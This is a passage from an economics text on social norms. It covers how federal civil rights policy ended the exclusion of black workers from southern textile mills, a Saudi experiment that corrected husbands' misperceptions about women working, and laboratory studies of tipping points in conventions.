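Mill jobs are a better test of the theory than lunch counters, because a mill's customers seldom see who made the cloth. From the late nineteenth century until the 1960s, southern textile mills kept black workers out of nearly all machine jobs. South Carolina was the only state that recorded employment in the industry by race every year. The economists James Heckman and Brook Payner used its records in 1989, partly in work with Richard Butler, to find out what ended the exclusion.

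The records cover two world wars, the boom of the 1920s, the Depression and the Korean War. Throughout those years, black men held less than 10 percent of the jobs and black women almost none, although black people made up nearly 40 percent of the population for much of the period. Their share of the jobs began to climb steeply in the mid-1960s.

A labour shortage, the obvious alternative to federal policy as an explanation, cannot easily account for the change in the 1960s. Mill wages were rising and employers needed a new source of workers, but there had been shortages before, and Wright notes that both world wars had only modest and temporary effects on the exclusion of black workers. The change in the 1960s also came almost simultaneously in all the state's textile counties, whatever their local economic conditions. Better schooling cannot easily explain such a sudden change either, since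 black schools had been improving gradually for decades.

It is harder to say which federal policy made the difference. Title VII of the Act, which banned discrimination in employment, took effect in 1965. That year, President Johnson also ordered government contractors to take active steps towards equal employment. Mills sold cloth for uniforms, and as the war in Vietnam grew, federal purchases from South Carolina firms rose from about $20 million in 1965 to about $120 million in 1966. A mill that hired black workers may have been protecting its contracts. Elsewhere, black employment rose more at firms with government contracts than at others. It also rose more at employers large enough to be covered by Title VII, and then rose at smaller employers after Congress extended the law to them in 1972. Wright considers it futile to separate the effects of the two policies, because the agencies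 worked together and many firms acted early to avoid trouble with any of them.

Heckman and Payner thought it plausible that employers facing a shortage of workers used the new law as an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. An employer who hired black workers in 1960 would have been defying white opinion in the mill town. In 1966, she could say that federal law left her no choice, and her rivals were doing the same. This would explain why neither the earlier shortages nor the weakly enforced law fully explains the change on its own, and why the change was so fast once both were in place.

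Wright's account of the managers only partly fits this interpretation. Few of them spoke up for Title VII, and textile employers declined to take part when the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission held hearings in Charlotte in 1967. We would expect this public silence from managers who feared their neighbours. But Wright also reports that many managers shared the prejudices of their white workers and expected black recruits to do worse work. When they hired black workers, they typically found "no discernible difference in productivity". This suggests that, besides any fear of the town, managers had held a false belief about ability, which experience corrected.

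Other employers did not want an excuse to stop discriminating. At one North Carolina power station, Duke Power had confined black workers to a labour department where the highest wage was $1.645 an hour, while the lowest-paid white worker earned $1.875. When Title VII took effect, a company that had been discriminating reluctantly could have let them transfer and blamed the government. Duke Power instead introduced a test that same day for anyone who wanted to transfer out. The janitors who challenged the test did not win until 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

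In the 1980s the Reagan administration cut the budgets of the enforcement agencies and proposed to dismantle affirmative action. Business groups successfully opposed the proposal, and black southerners kept much of their economic gains. If only penalties had been holding discrimination back, it should have returned when they became less likely. Its failure to return would fit a community that had moved from one self-sustaining norm to another. It would also fit large firms that had already built personnel departments around the old rules and still expected private lawsuits.

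### Telling husbands what other husbands think

Pressure from law and protest changed the South. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested a much gentler remedy in Saudi Arabia. By custom, Saudi husbands usually made the final decision about whether their wives took a job, and few women worked outside the home.

The researchers brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 from the same part of the city. Each man said privately whether he thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. Eighty-seven percent agreed, but about three-quarters of the men guessed too low. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session.

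Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, about 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, against 6 percent of the other wives, and about 6 percent had interviewed for one, against 1 percent. The difference in how many wives were working was small and could have been due to chance.

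The researchers chose at random whom to inform, so neither the economy nor the Saudi reforms of those years can explain the gaps. How the men interpreted the information is less certain. A man may have worried about his neighbours' opinion and learned that he had little to fear, or he may have concluded that if so many men approved of women working, it was probably a good idea. The result also does not separate the wish for esteem from fear of worse treatment, since other men's approval would reassure him on both counts. The husbands also reported their wives' job searches themselves, and those who had heard the figure may have been more willing to mention them.

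This remedy can work only if people overestimate their neighbours' support for the norm. The shopkeeper in the earlier example, whose threshold was 54 percent, treats everyone alike if she guesses that support is 50 percent. If it is actually 70 percent, correcting her guess makes her start serving outsiders last. Oh found that people's guesses about caste norms in Odisha were close to the truth, so a campaign of this kind would have had little to correct there.

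### How many people have to switch

Even people who know that everyone wants a change may wait for others to act first. A few laboratory experiments have measured how many people have to act before the rest follow.

Damon Centola and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), had ten online groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a person in a photograph. Participants earned money when they and a random partner gave the same name. Once a group had a convention, the researchers added people who were told to always use the same alternative name. These newcomers overturned the convention when they made up at least about a quarter of the group. When there were fewer of them, hardly anyone else switched.

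In a theory like Young's, the share of people needed to change a convention depends on the payoffs and on how far back people remember, so it won't always be a quarter. The experiment was also an easy case, because nobody preferred the old name to the new one. People who get 70 percent of a pie under the existing convention have a reason to resist, and those who challenge them lose money in every meeting until the convention changes.

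In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied when groups abandon a harmful norm. As in Duffy and Lafky's experiment, members' preferences gradually moved away from an established choice, but anyone who abandoned it early paid a penalty for differing from the others. A simple threshold model, in which people switch once they expect enough others to do so, correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96 percent of cases. Many groups kept it. This happened even when members chose the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned the norm when the researchers helped members reach a common understanding of what they would gain by changing.

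Timur Kuran has used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. If people hide their real opinions, nobody knows how few defectors it would take for many others to follow. Wright's address *The Civil Rights Revolution as Economic History* places the civil rights movement among these unanticipated revolutions because it succeeded so quickly and so broadly. The comparison fits the merchants who discovered in 1963 that their customers would stay, but it fits less well the situation that autumn, when many businesses had already desegregated and the others did not follow until Congress made them.
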